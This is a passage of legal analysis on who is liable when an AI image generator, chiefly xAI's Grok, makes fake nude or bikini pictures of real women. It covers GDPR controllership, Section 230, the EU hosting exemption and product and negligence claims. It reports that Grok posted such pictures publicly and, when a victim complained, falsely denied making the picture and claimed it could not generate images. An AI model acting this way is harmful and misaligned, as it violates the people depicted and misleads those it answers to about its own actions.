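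In *Russmedia Digital and Inform Media Press* (2025), decided on 2 December 2025, the CJEU accepted that the advertiser had mainly determined the purposes and means of the processing, but held that Russmedia was a controller too. As Woods (2025) explains in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, the court relied on its earlier case law, under which a company may be a controller if it influences the processing for its own reasons and thereby helps decide why and how it happens.

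Russmedia had its own purposes because it published advertisements for commercial gain. Its terms of use let it copy, modify and translate them, and pass them on to partners, whenever it liked. It also helped determine the means, since it ran the marketplace on which the advertisement appeared. The judges added that an operator decides essential means if it sets the intended audience, presentation or duration of advertisements, or the headings under which they appear.

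Russmedia objected that it had only provided a hosting service. The judges accepted that it had no part in the advertiser's malicious aim and didn't know the advertisement was false. But Russmedia shared a different purpose, to make the data available to internet users and profit from the publication. Allowing anonymous advertisements also made it easier to publish people's data without their consent. The judges said an operator can't escape responsibility merely because it didn't decide what the advertisement contained.

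As a controller, Russmedia had to do much more than respond to complaints. Before publication, the operator of such a marketplace must:

- identify advertisements that contain sensitive data;
- check whether the advertiser is the person the data are about;
- if not, refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that this person explicitly consented or that another exception applies.

The operator must also take security measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements. The hosting exemption does not release it from any of these duties. The duty to screen applies only where the operator knows or ought to know that users may post sensitive data. If someone later copies an advertisement, that does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate.

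The court also confirmed, following *Meta Platforms*, that false information about a person's sex life can be sensitive data. However, the advertisement in this case was meant to be believed, unlike an obvious fake.

Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning goes. The court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had taken the opposite view, that the advertiser alone determined the purpose, as LexBlog recounts. The law firm Reed Smith points out that platforms with narrower terms of use might not be controllers. Woods reads the judges' reasons as alternatives, any one of which might be enough. Many other services have broad terms, allow anonymous posts and earn money from advertising, Woods notes, and X does all three.

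### Why an image generator's provider may be a joint controller

The argument for applying *Russmedia* to an image generator has four premises:

1. Making a new picture of a real woman from her photograph is processing of her personal data.
2. A company that influences processing for its own purposes, and so helps to determine the purposes and means, is a controller.
3. The provider has purposes of its own, such as attracting subscribers, filling a social network with content or collecting training data.
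4. The provider decides essential means, such as which photographs the tool accepts, what the model will do to them, how long the pictures are kept and who can see them.

If all four are true, the provider is a controller for generating the picture, and the user is one too unless the household exemption applies. After the Lithuanian case, it doesn't matter that they never agreed on anything beyond the terms of service.

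The weakest premise is that the provider has purposes of its own. The CJEU referred to commercial purposes "which go beyond the mere provision of a service". If a photo editor charges a monthly fee, deletes every picture at once and never trains on any of them, its provider wants the user's money but arguably has no purpose of its own for this woman's picture. Similarly, few people would call the maker of an online word processor a controller of the poison-pen letters users write with it.

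xAI is in a weaker position than such a provider. Grok's public replies give people something to look at on X and advertise what Grok can do, and Musk himself promoted the feature with a picture of himself. The premise is easier still to establish for an app that sells nothing but undressing. Its provider can hardly say that only the user had that purpose.

#### The user chooses the victim and the content

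Providers can reply that the picture of this woman exists only because of the user, who chose her, uploaded her photo and decided how the picture would show her. On this argument, the provider only built a tool that can make such pictures of anyone.

The CJEU treated Russmedia as a controller even though the advertiser had written the entire advertisement. The provider of an image generator contributes more than Russmedia did, because its model produces the picture. According to Asato, xAI also rewrote users' requests. The CJEU had already held in *Google Spain* (2014) that a search engine is a controller of personal data on pages that other people wrote. The user's choices are better treated as a reason to give him a larger share of the responsibility, which *Russmedia* allows because joint controllers can be responsible to different degrees.

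#### *Russmedia* was about publication

The objection that *Russmedia* was about publication is more serious. Every example of essential means in the judgment, from the audience to the headings, concerns how an advertisement reaches the public. The judges also justified the duty to screen by the risks of publication, since everyone on the internet can see the data and it may be impossible to have them deleted once other sites have copied them. A chatbot does not expose data in this way when it shows a picture to a single user.

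This is a good argument against transferring all of Russmedia's duties to a private app, but it is less convincing as an argument that the app's provider isn't a controller. The general test applies to any processing, and the earlier cases were about collecting visitors' data, not publishing it. The provider of a private app must still design it with the risks in mind, including the obvious risk that users will publish the pictures themselves.

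The objection doesn't help xAI with the pictures that @grok posted on X, because xAI both generated the pictures and chose to reply in public. That is closer to a marketplace writing its own advertisements than to what Russmedia did.

#### Nobody can check everything

Woods doubts that services can easily meet the duty to screen. An operator arguably has to scan everything to find the sensitive content, yet EU law forbids states from imposing general monitoring on hosts. The CJEU said the GDPR's requirements don't amount to general monitoring but didn't explain why. It is also unclear how thoroughly an operator must verify people's identities, and whether people will still be able to post anonymously.

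An image generator's provider has an easier task in one respect, because its computers already process every request and it can refuse to undress people in photographs without finding out who they are. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the prompts that Reuters gave them. Some people who want revealing pictures of themselves will not get them, but that seems a fairly small drawback.

Ordinary conversation is a much harder case. Someone who asks a chatbot how to support a friend with depression has given it sensitive data about the friend, who hasn't consented. If the provider is a controller for everything its users type, it may break Article 9's ban on processing such data thousands of times an hour, and no filter could prevent this without making the chatbot useless. Any sensible reading of *Russmedia* has to avoid that result.

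In *GC and Others* (2019), the CJEU held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine must examine a link when the affected person asks it to, but needn't check the whole web in advance. A court could treat an AI provider the same way when a user mentions a friend's illness in passing. It could still expect the provider to block requests to undress people in photos from the start, because this abuse is predictable and the provider can recognise it from the request itself.

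Woods explains that CJEU judgments made before the end of 2020 remain precedents in the UK. *Russmedia* is too recent to bind British courts. In Asato's case, the High Court therefore has to start from *Wirtschaftsakademie* and *Fashion ID*, but can decide for itself whether *Russmedia* is a sound continuation of them.

### What regulators say about the supply chain

Regulators have mostly considered how to divide the roles between a company that supplies a model and another company that uses it. In *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* (August 2024), the ICO regards a company that builds a consumer app on its own model as the controller, because that company alone decides the purposes and means. This supports Asato's argument about Grok's own app, although the ICO wasn't considering people who use an app against somebody else.

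The ICO's more controversial suggestion was that suppliers of closed models, which customers can use but can't inspect or alter, would often be joint controllers with their customers. These suppliers often describe themselves as processors, but the ICO reasoned that their decisions about training data, model architecture and safeguards largely determine in advance what will happen when a customer uses the model. A customer that runs an open model on its own computers for its own purposes is more likely to be a separate controller.

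The ICO's consultation drew 16 responses. Developers accepted that they were controllers while building a model, but most of the technology sector wanted to be processors once customers were using it. One company argued that joint controllership creates confusion and that clear contracts would work better. A trade body warned that the stronger party could push its obligations onto the weaker one. In *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, published in December 2024, the ICO kept its position. It also rejected the argument that a supplier remains a processor when it uses a customer's data to improve its own model, because the customer also benefits.

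The Swedish regulator, IMY, examined similar questions in 2026 in a three-month pilot project with Eggsplain, a company that supplies AI infrastructure and applications. Its report, *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), is mainly about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on more specialised data. A supplier that uses personal data to fine-tune a model is normally a controller if it does so for its own product development, and a processor if it does so on a customer's instructions and for that customer's purposes. If the supplier and customer decide together why and how to use the data, they are joint controllers, but a shared economic interest isn't enough to make them so.

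Once the application is in use, IMY regards the customer as the controller in principle, and the supplier as a processor if the supplier runs the technical environment, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. In IMY's view, a supplier has no role under the GDPR if it only makes someone else's application available, has no access to personal data, and decides neither the purpose nor the essential means of processing. The site describes it as doubtful that companies can separate these situations so clearly in practice.

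IMY thus leaves more room for suppliers to be processors than the ICO does, partly because the two considered different examples. IMY had in mind a customer who knows what it wants and can give instructions, while the ICO was worried about customers who have to accept a closed model as it is. The operator of a nudification app that rents a general image model could resemble either kind of customer. It knows exactly what it wants, but whether the model will do it depends on the supplier's safeguards.

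### Five ways of supplying a tool

The table applies the test to five common arrangements. Each entry gives the most likely answer, since the facts can always change it.

| Set-up | Provider or developer of the model | Others in the chain | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bot account, such as @grok on X | Controller for generating and posting the picture | The user is a joint controller, because a public post isn't a household activity. The network is probably a controller for publication | How to divide responsibility between the bot's provider and the network |
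| Private chat app | Probably a controller for generating and storing the picture, and certainly one if it reuses the picture for training | The user may be exempt until he shares the picture widely | Whether selling a service is enough of a purpose of its own |
| API (a connection through which another firm's app uses the model) | Processor if it really follows the firm's instructions, otherwise a joint controller | The firm behind the app is a controller, like the provider of a private chat app | Whether the supplier's safeguards count as essential means. The ICO leans towards joint controllership for closed models |
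| Enterprise deployment, such as an assistant for a company's staff | Usually a processor, but a controller for any training it does for itself | The employer is the controller for work tasks. An employee who makes a fake nude of a colleague for his own ends is probably a controller himself | Whether the employer took adequate measures against misuse |
| Downloaded weights (the model's parameters, run on the user's own computer) | Probably no role in generating the picture | The user is the only controller, if he isn't exempt | Whether the weights themselves contain personal data, in which case publishing them is processing too |

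Someone who trains an open-weight model has as much influence on what it can draw as xAI has on what Grok can draw, so the developer's influence doesn't decrease steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. But the open-weight developer isn't involved in the particular operation: it never receives the photo, can't refuse the request and doesn't know that the picture exists. Under *Fashion ID*, a company is responsible only for operations whose purposes and means it actually helps to determine. Although a very broad reading of "influence" would make the developer a controller anyway, it is difficult to see how those operations could include a picture that a stranger makes on his own computer years later.

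### Design duties for companies that aren't controllers

Article 25 of the GDPR comes closest to requiring safeguards in AI tools. It obliges controllers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures both when they decide how to process data and when they process it. Which measures are appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people. For an image generator, a filter that stops users from digitally undressing people is an obvious candidate, especially now that competitors have one.

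But Article 25 binds only controllers. In recital 78, the legislators wrote that producers of applications and services "should be encouraged to take into account the right to data protection" in their designs. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the articles don't contain. So if a developer has no role in the processing, an affected person can't sue it under Article 25 for leaving out even an inexpensive filter.

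Critics noticed this gap before image generators became popular. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020* (2020), McAuley, Edwards and colleagues responded to the EDPB's consultation by asking it to clarify how technology providers influence the purposes and means of processing, especially when they have much more power than their customers. Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, goes further in *Addressing the Responsibility Gap in Data Protection by Design* (2022). She argues that responsibility for design should extend to the suppliers who develop AI systems. She thinks it should focus on preventing future harm and be shared among the people who shape a technology, instead of resting on the controller alone.

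The practical case for this is strong. The supplier makes the most important design decisions, often before any controller exists, and a small firm that rents a model can do little to change them. A filter in the model can also protect people from every app built on it. The main argument against it is that a supplier can't always tell which uses are lawful. The same image-editing function may serve both a swimwear retailer whose models have consented and a user who is humiliating a colleague. A general duty could push suppliers to block both uses, or to monitor their customers' data too closely.

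That difficulty is smaller for undressing tools, because a supplier can recognise the abuse without knowing much about the customer. The GDPR already offers an indirect way to get safeguards from suppliers. Under Article 28, controllers may use only processors who provide sufficient guarantees of data protection, so a careful customer can insist on safeguards before it signs a contract, as a hospital probably will. This fails when the controller doesn't want safeguards, as with the operator of a nudification app, who is legally the controller.

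## Whether legal immunity for hosts covers AI output

A claimant who has found the right company to sue may still face a defense under Section 230 or the EU's hosting exemption. Both protect hosts because a site with millions of users can't check everything they say. An image generator also has millions of users, and its output depends on their requests, but it creates new pictures rather than just storing users' material.

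### The three elements of Section 230

In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had put fake profiles of her on Yahoo, with nude photographs and her work phone number, and Yahoo had failed to take them down. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim. It divided the statute's main sentence into three elements, and a defendant needs all of them:

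1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", a term that covers practically any website or app.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. That information came from "another information content provider".

The first element is rarely disputed. The second depends on how the claimant frames her case. A claim that xAI gave publicity to a fake nude treats the company as a publisher, but a claim that Grok is a defective product may not.

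Generative AI mainly complicates the third condition for immunity, that someone else provided the content. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) explains that, under the definition Congress wrote, anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information counts as an information content provider. One picture can therefore have two providers. If xAI is one of them, it loses its immunity for that picture, even if the user is the other.

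Section 230 immunity also does not cover intellectual property claims, and courts disagree on whether this exception includes claims over the use of a person's likeness. The Third Circuit held that it can in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a case about a newsreader whose photograph appeared in dating advertisements. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal intellectual property law, which excludes these claims because they arise under state law.

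### Material contribution and neutral tools

Almost every website helps shape its users' posts, if only by supplying a form to fill in. If that were enough to make a website a co-creator, Section 230 would protect very few websites. Courts therefore ask whether the website materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

The test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A flat-sharing site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to say who they were willing to live with. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the resulting profiles, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. But the site kept its protection for a blank box headed "Additional Comments", because it hadn't told users what to write there. The court added that an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's post contributes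 nothing unlawful, but one who deletes "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a work of art has made the post defamatory.

In other cases, courts have protected sites that offer neutral tools. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), an impostor had made a dating profile of an actress, with her pictures and home address. The dating site had written the questionnaire and its multiple-choice answers, but the impostor had chosen among them, so the actress's privacy claim failed. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a man died after buying drugs from someone he had met on a forum. The forum had recommended groups to him and notified him of replies, but it was immune because it did this for all users, whatever they discussed.

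Section 230 is less likely to protect companies when their own processing introduces the problem. Villanueva considers *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022) a closer analogy for Grok. The defendant compiled reports on people from public records, and the appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect it from claims over inaccuracies that its own processing had allegedly produced. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was the content provider of the dossiers it sold on people, although much of the raw information came from elsewhere.

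### From the photograph to the post

A South Carolina woman who is one of the plaintiffs in a class action against xAI says she posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X on 2 January 2026. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), she found the next day that Grok had used the photo to generate an image of her and posted it publicly. The three elements apply differently to each stage of such a case.

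She provided the original photograph herself, so xAI did not create it. But that photograph is lawful, and she isn't suing over it.

The plaintiffs say that users typed prompts such as "Remove her clothes." Section 230 would protect X from a claim over displaying these prompts because users wrote them.

Some image generators expand a short request into a longer one before creating the image. If the system adds only "soft daylight, high resolution", this resembles correcting someone's spelling. If it adds sexual details that no one requested, as Jess Asato says xAI has admitted in her English case, it is much more like deleting the "not" from a sentence and making it defamatory. A claimant may need the company's logs to find out what the system added.

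When a user asks a model to make a nude image from a photograph of a woman, the photograph supplies her face and perhaps her pose, and the prompt supplies the idea. The model generates the naked body that makes the picture unlawful, so no user provided that part in any ordinary sense.

Section 230 protects publishing other people's material, so xAI doesn't lose its defence merely because @grok posts its pictures in public. But if xAI helped to create a picture, it has published its own material. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether generating the image, or rewriting the user's prompt if that happened, counts as helping to create it.

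### The output as the provider's own content

A claimant can argue that the company built and runs the system that produced the unlawful part of the picture, and so is at least partly responsible for creating it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that they don't think it covers generative AI. A company could reply that a model only recombines what it learned from other people's pictures. The law professor Eugene Volokh's answer, as summarised in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, is that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and this doesn't excuse them when they defame someone.

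*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) analyses the most useful ruling for claimants, *Bouck v. Meta* (2026). Fraudsters had advertised Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram. Investors who lost money alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used AI to generate some of the ads' text and images. On 24 March, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the words without the fraudsters' input, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta." His reasoning could easily extend to content that Grok generates at a user's request.

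A court following *Bouck* in a case about a fake nude would have to find that the model added something material to what makes the picture unlawful. It wouldn't have to find that xAI wanted the picture or knew about it.

### The user as author

xAI's best argument is that the wrong lies in the decision to undress a particular woman without her consent, and that only the user made that decision. Judge Seeborg provided some support for this on the same day as *Bouck*. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent advertisements that used their likenesses. He dismissed the case because the "core illegality", the choice to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and pretend that they endorsed the investments, was the fraudsters' alone. Meta had only given them neutral means of reaching an audience.

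A court would have to go further than *Suddeth* to protect an image generator, because the advertisements in that case were finished before Meta's algorithms distributed them, whereas Grok makes the picture. The court would also have to find that the user was the picture's only author, on the ground that the model merely carried out his instructions and added nothing of its own to the illegality.

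That is plausible for some uses of AI. If a user uploads a fake nude made elsewhere and asks a model to sharpen it, the unlawful content already exists. It is also plausible for ordinary editing software, in which the user paints the body himself. It is much less plausible when he types four words and receives a photorealistic body, most of whose details he never thought about.

A tool also stops being neutral if its maker encourages unlawful use. Two state attorneys general allege that xAI built Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If true, this would count against xAI, but its weight is limited because nudity is often lawful. A claimant would have a stronger case by showing that xAI encouraged users to undress real people in images, or kept the feature available after learning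 that they were doing so.

xAI has acted on its own theory by suing a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that other plaintiffs are arguing the opposite against the company. But the man may well have broken Grok's terms of use whether or not xAI is a co-author of the images.

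### Whose speech it is

xAI's position is more awkward in Minnesota, where it is challenging a state law against nudification tools under the First Amendment. Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a book on Section 230, asked on MPR News (2026) whether the speech rights in AI use belong to the company, the person typing the prompt or the person receiving the answer. If xAI says that Grok's pictures are its own speech, it becomes harder to argue in other cases that they are information from somebody else, as Section 230 immunity requires.

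Minnesota has the reverse problem. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) argues that xAI "is not engaging in speech" and only supplies a tool with which users speak. That argument would help a company claiming immunity under Section 230, which covers content provided by others.

Neither side strictly contradicts itself. The First Amendment also protects people who publish what others have written, as newspapers do with readers' letters, so a company can have speech rights in a picture without having created it. Still, a judge who has heard that Grok's output expresses xAI's own choices may be less willing to believe that xAI contributed nothing to it.

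### Rulings and bills so far

By early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a company whose model generated an intimate image. Baldocchi's statement that platforms offering generative AI receive this protection is therefore too definite. The question could come up in the South Carolina woman's class action. A federal judge refused on 28 September to pause that case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Miller (2026) noted in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the question could also come up in the Tennessee teenagers' case.

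*Bouck* is weaker authority than it looks. The judge assumed that the investors' allegations were true and made no findings of fact, as the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress. He then dismissed the case in June on a different ground. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the advertisements. The judge reasoned that if Meta had done so, the investors were really suing over false statements that led them to buy shares, and a federal statute bars such class actions under state law.

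Privacy claimants should fare better, because a court's finding that xAI created and posted a picture would defeat the Section 230 defence and help to prove that xAI itself published or exploited the woman's likeness.

The trend seems to favour claimants. In July, two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, a firm that also acts for OpenAI, wrote that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the dismissal stage in generative AI cases (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026). On 10 August the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't give companies immunity from being sued. In practice, a company that fails to get a case dismissed will usually have to keep defending it before it can appeal. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) strongly criticises the decision,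 arguing that the main benefit of Section 230 was getting bad cases thrown out as early as possible. That benefit matters most to small companies, which may settle a weak claim because they can't afford to fight it.

Congress hasn't settled whether hosts' legal immunity covers AI output. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill clarifying that AI companies have no immunity for content their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and the Senate did not pass it (Fortune, 2025). Because Hawley presented the bill as a clarification, little can be inferred from its failure about what the law already is.

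### The EU's hosting exemption

The European exemption is now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), and the UK has kept an older version. Once a host learns of illegal content, it keeps its protection only if it acts quickly to remove the content or block access to it. In a claim for damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A court can order the host to stop an infringement even if the exemption applies.

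The host must also have played a neutral role. In *Google France* (2010), the CJEU described this as merely technical, automatic and passive conduct, so that the host neither knows nor controls what it stores. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it held that a marketplace isn't neutral if it helps sellers promote particular offers or improve their presentation. But in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), it held that a video platform doesn't lose the exemption simply because it indexes uploads and recommends videos automatically.

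The exemption doesn't cover a model's output, even if, as an AI company might argue, the model is automatic too and no employee sees the pictures. Article 3 of the DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user has provided, at that user's request. Feng explains in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs Drawing Experience on Internet Intermediary* that what a model generates is not information of that kind. The user provides the photograph and the prompt, and the company returns something else. Under Recital 18, the exemption also isn't meant for information that comes from the provider itself. A generator's provider could still use the exemption for photographs that users upload and leave in their accounts, but few legal claims will be about those.

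Techdirt reports that the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly responsible for its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, because they are Google's own content and not just a list of search results. The summaries had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, and the court issued a temporary injunction. The ruling is preliminary and concerned companies' reputations, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a generated picture that no website contained before.

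Feng would reject that route to liability because the AI system, not the provider, produces the content. On this view, the provider should be liable under German law only if it neglects a duty of care, normally after someone has notified it of an infringement. It is hard to see why a company should answer less directly for a machine that it designed, runs and profits from. The two approaches may lead to similar results for undressing tools, because Feng accepts that applications with a higher risk of infringement may have to be monitored from the start.

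None of this affects claims under the GDPR. *Toward A Two-Tier Liability Regime For Online Platforms* (Chafiol, 2025) confirms that, since *Russmedia*, a controller can't use the hosting exemption to escape its data protection duties.

### A generator, a host and a company that does both

If a user makes a fake nude of a woman with another company's app and uploads it to X, X is only a host. In the US, it has a very strong defence, even if it ignores the woman's complaints. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a ruling that Section 230 barred a claim against X over pornography that a user had posted. In the EU, X is exempt from liability until it learns of the picture, and a sufficiently precise complaint gives it that knowledge.

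The company behind the app, by contrast, can't plausibly call itself a host of the picture in the EU, and in the US it would need a court to accept that the user was the sole author. But it has a practical advantage over X, because the woman may never discover which app the user chose.

With @grok, one company generates the pictures and another company in the same group, X, hosts them. X could argue that the pictures come from "another" content provider, even though that provider owns X. The claimant would answer that X helped to create the pictures by building Grok into its reply function. No court appears to have decided this either. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in California on 23 January, avoids the question by naming only the two xAI companies as defendants and alleging that Grok itself created the images.

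Under Article 6(2) of the EU's DSA, a host loses the exemption if the user who provided the content was acting under the host's authority or control. This rule fits this case poorly because the "user" is xAI, which controls X rather than being controlled by it. An affected person in the EU can largely avoid this problem by reporting the picture to X, which must then remove it quickly to keep the exemption.

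## Claims for unsafe design, negligence and misleading safety promises

A claimant can also argue that, before any user typed a prompt, the company had built a dangerous product, released it carelessly or misled people about its safety. None of these claims requires her to prove that the company invaded her privacy or shared in the user's plan. Section 230 is also less likely to bar them, because they concern the company's own decisions.

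Jane Doe, the South Carolina woman whose clothed photo Grok turned into a bikini picture, makes several of these arguments in her class action against xAI. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) lists eleven claims in the suit, including product liability, negligence and public nuisance.

### Safer designs

A product has a design defect if its design makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. Most American courts compare the design's risks with its benefits, and many require the claimant to identify a feasible safer design, such as a guard on a circular saw. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the claimant need only show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Liability is strict, so the manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful.

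The claimant need not have bought or used the product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed people to sue the manufacturer of an allegedly defective car that had swerved into theirs. It reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who can inspect what they buy. Someone whose photo a stranger gives to Grok is in much the same position as the people whose car was hit.

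Doe proposes several safer designs in the *Class Action Complaint*. xAI could have removed sexual images from Grok's training data, or hired outside experts to try to bypass Grok's safeguards before release (red teaming). It could have filtered prompts, instructed the model not to undress real people, and used a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) to check each picture before anyone saw it. Doe says competitors such as OpenAI and Google already use such measures.

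She also argues that Grok shouldn't have posted such pictures in public and should have been able to delete its own posts. When she complained to Grok, it denied having made the picture and claimed that it couldn't generate images. X removed the picture on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it.

Letting users digitally undress strangers has no obvious benefit. xAI's better argument is that filters also block some lawful pictures, but competing tools refuse requests to undress people and are still useful.

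Doe overstates her case when she says that each of several safeguards would have prevented the pictures. A model trained without nude images can still generate a picture of someone in a bikini, and prompt filters miss euphemisms. But she only has to show that a feasible design would probably have stopped the picture of her, which is easy to believe if the user asked for it in plain words.

In the alternative, Doe claims a manufacturing defect, which means that a product departs from its maker's own design, as a cracked bottle does. Musk gave this argument some support in a 14 January post, reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). He wrote that Grok was "supposed" to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, "not real ones". However, all users get the same model, so it is odd to call Grok a faulty copy. Musk's rule also didn't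 clearly forbid Doe's picture, which showed her in a bikini.

### Whether software is a product

Strict liability applies to products, traditionally meaning physical goods, and not to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in a book is not a product, although it suggested that software might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that an algorithm that helped judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product.

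*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the leading ruling on generative AI. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued the company. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the mother's product liability claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed this distinction.

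A New York judge took a similar approach the following month in *Nazario v. ByteDance* (2025). A boy had died while riding on top of a subway train, and his mother blamed videos that TikTok and Instagram had shown him. The judge let her product liability claims proceed. Courts in California are divided. In 2023, a state judge in Los Angeles rejected product liability claims against social media companies but allowed negligence claims. A month later, a federal judge in Oakland examined the services feature by feature and let some of the product liability claims continue.

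Doe's case is in the same federal district as the Oakland one. If her judge also considers each feature separately, the missing filter and delete function look like product defects. xAI can reply that Doe is really complaining about what one picture expressed, which would make her case more like the one about the mushroom encyclopedia. That reply seems weak, because the encyclopedia's publisher had printed a mistake, whereas Doe complains that Grok did what the user asked. The rulings for claimants in these cases only allowed the claims to continue, without deciding whether the products were defective.

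### Negligence and the user's deliberate wrong

A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether Grok is a product. The claimant must show that the company owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm for which the law allows compensation. Doe argues that xAI owed a duty to everyone whose photographs Grok alters.

xAI can answer that the user caused the harm. When one person is careless and another then deliberately does wrong, courts often hold that the second act breaks the causal chain. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the chain does not break if the likelihood of that very act is what made the first person careless. A hotel that fits bedroom doors with broken locks can't excuse itself by blaming the burglar.

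California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to reach him killed another motorist by forcing him off the road. The court held the station liable because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. In *A.M. v. Omegle* (2022), a video chat site had paired an eleven-year-old girl with a man who then abused her. A federal judge in Oregon let her design claims against the site proceed even though the abuse was the man's deliberate crime.

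*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) favours xAI. A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video calling app, crashed into a family's car and killed a child. The parents argued that Apple should have made the app lock itself at driving speed. A California appeal court dismissed the case, partly because the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote. Grok's role was much less remote because it made the picture that did the harm. Musk also promoted the feature, which makes the radio contest a natural comparison.

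There is a good deal of evidence that xAI could foresee the abuse. Doe cites a reporter who asked Grok for pictures of Taylor Swift in August 2025, without asking for nudity, and received topless videos. On 15 August, a coalition of fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) asked the authorities to investigate Grok Imagine, the image and video generator. The federation's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) notes that the tool was then part of a standalone app that had some obstacles to using real photos. xAI could argue that the 2025 warning was about a different product, but the later version on X was easier to abuse.

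The California Attorney General's demand that xAI stop is less useful to Doe. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, the letter gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the images and listed the state laws it was allegedly violating. After that, xAI could hardly deny knowing about the problem. But Grok had already made the picture of Doe on 3 January, before the letter was sent, so the letter helps only people whom users targeted later.

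xAI maintains that its users deliberately evaded its safeguards. In the statement that Silverman quotes, a spokesperson said that they had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". This is a good answer if a user disguised a request so cleverly that no reasonable filter would have caught it. It is a poor answer to requests like "Remove her clothes", or to the undisguised prompts in Reuters' test. The statement is about "explicit" images, so the company may not have had the bikini pictures in mind at all.

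#### Distress without physical injury

The type of harm may be a bigger obstacle than the user's role. Strict product liability developed to cover physical injury and property damage. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court confirmed that state law recognises no general duty to avoid carelessly causing emotional distress. To recover for such distress, a claimant usually needs a physical injury, a special relationship with the defendant or another duty imposed by law.

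Doe alleges severe distress, loss of privacy, damage to her reputation and about five hours of unpaid absence from work. The lost pay alone would rarely justify suing a large company, and a judge may doubt that she can recover for the other harms in a product claim. Her claims for appropriation, defamation and intentional infliction of emotional distress don't have this problem, though each is hard to prove for other reasons.

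#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. Doe argues that the public has a right to be free of sexual deepfakes made without consent. If a court agreed, it could order xAI to remove the danger for everyone, not just for her. As a private claimant, she must also have suffered a special kind of harm, and she says she did because the picture was of her.

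American courts disagree on how far public nuisance extends to products. A California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), but in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned one against the opioid manufacturer Johnson & Johnson. Doe's more basic difficulty is that the right not to be digitally undressed looks like a private right that each person has, rather than one the public shares, such as the right to use a road.

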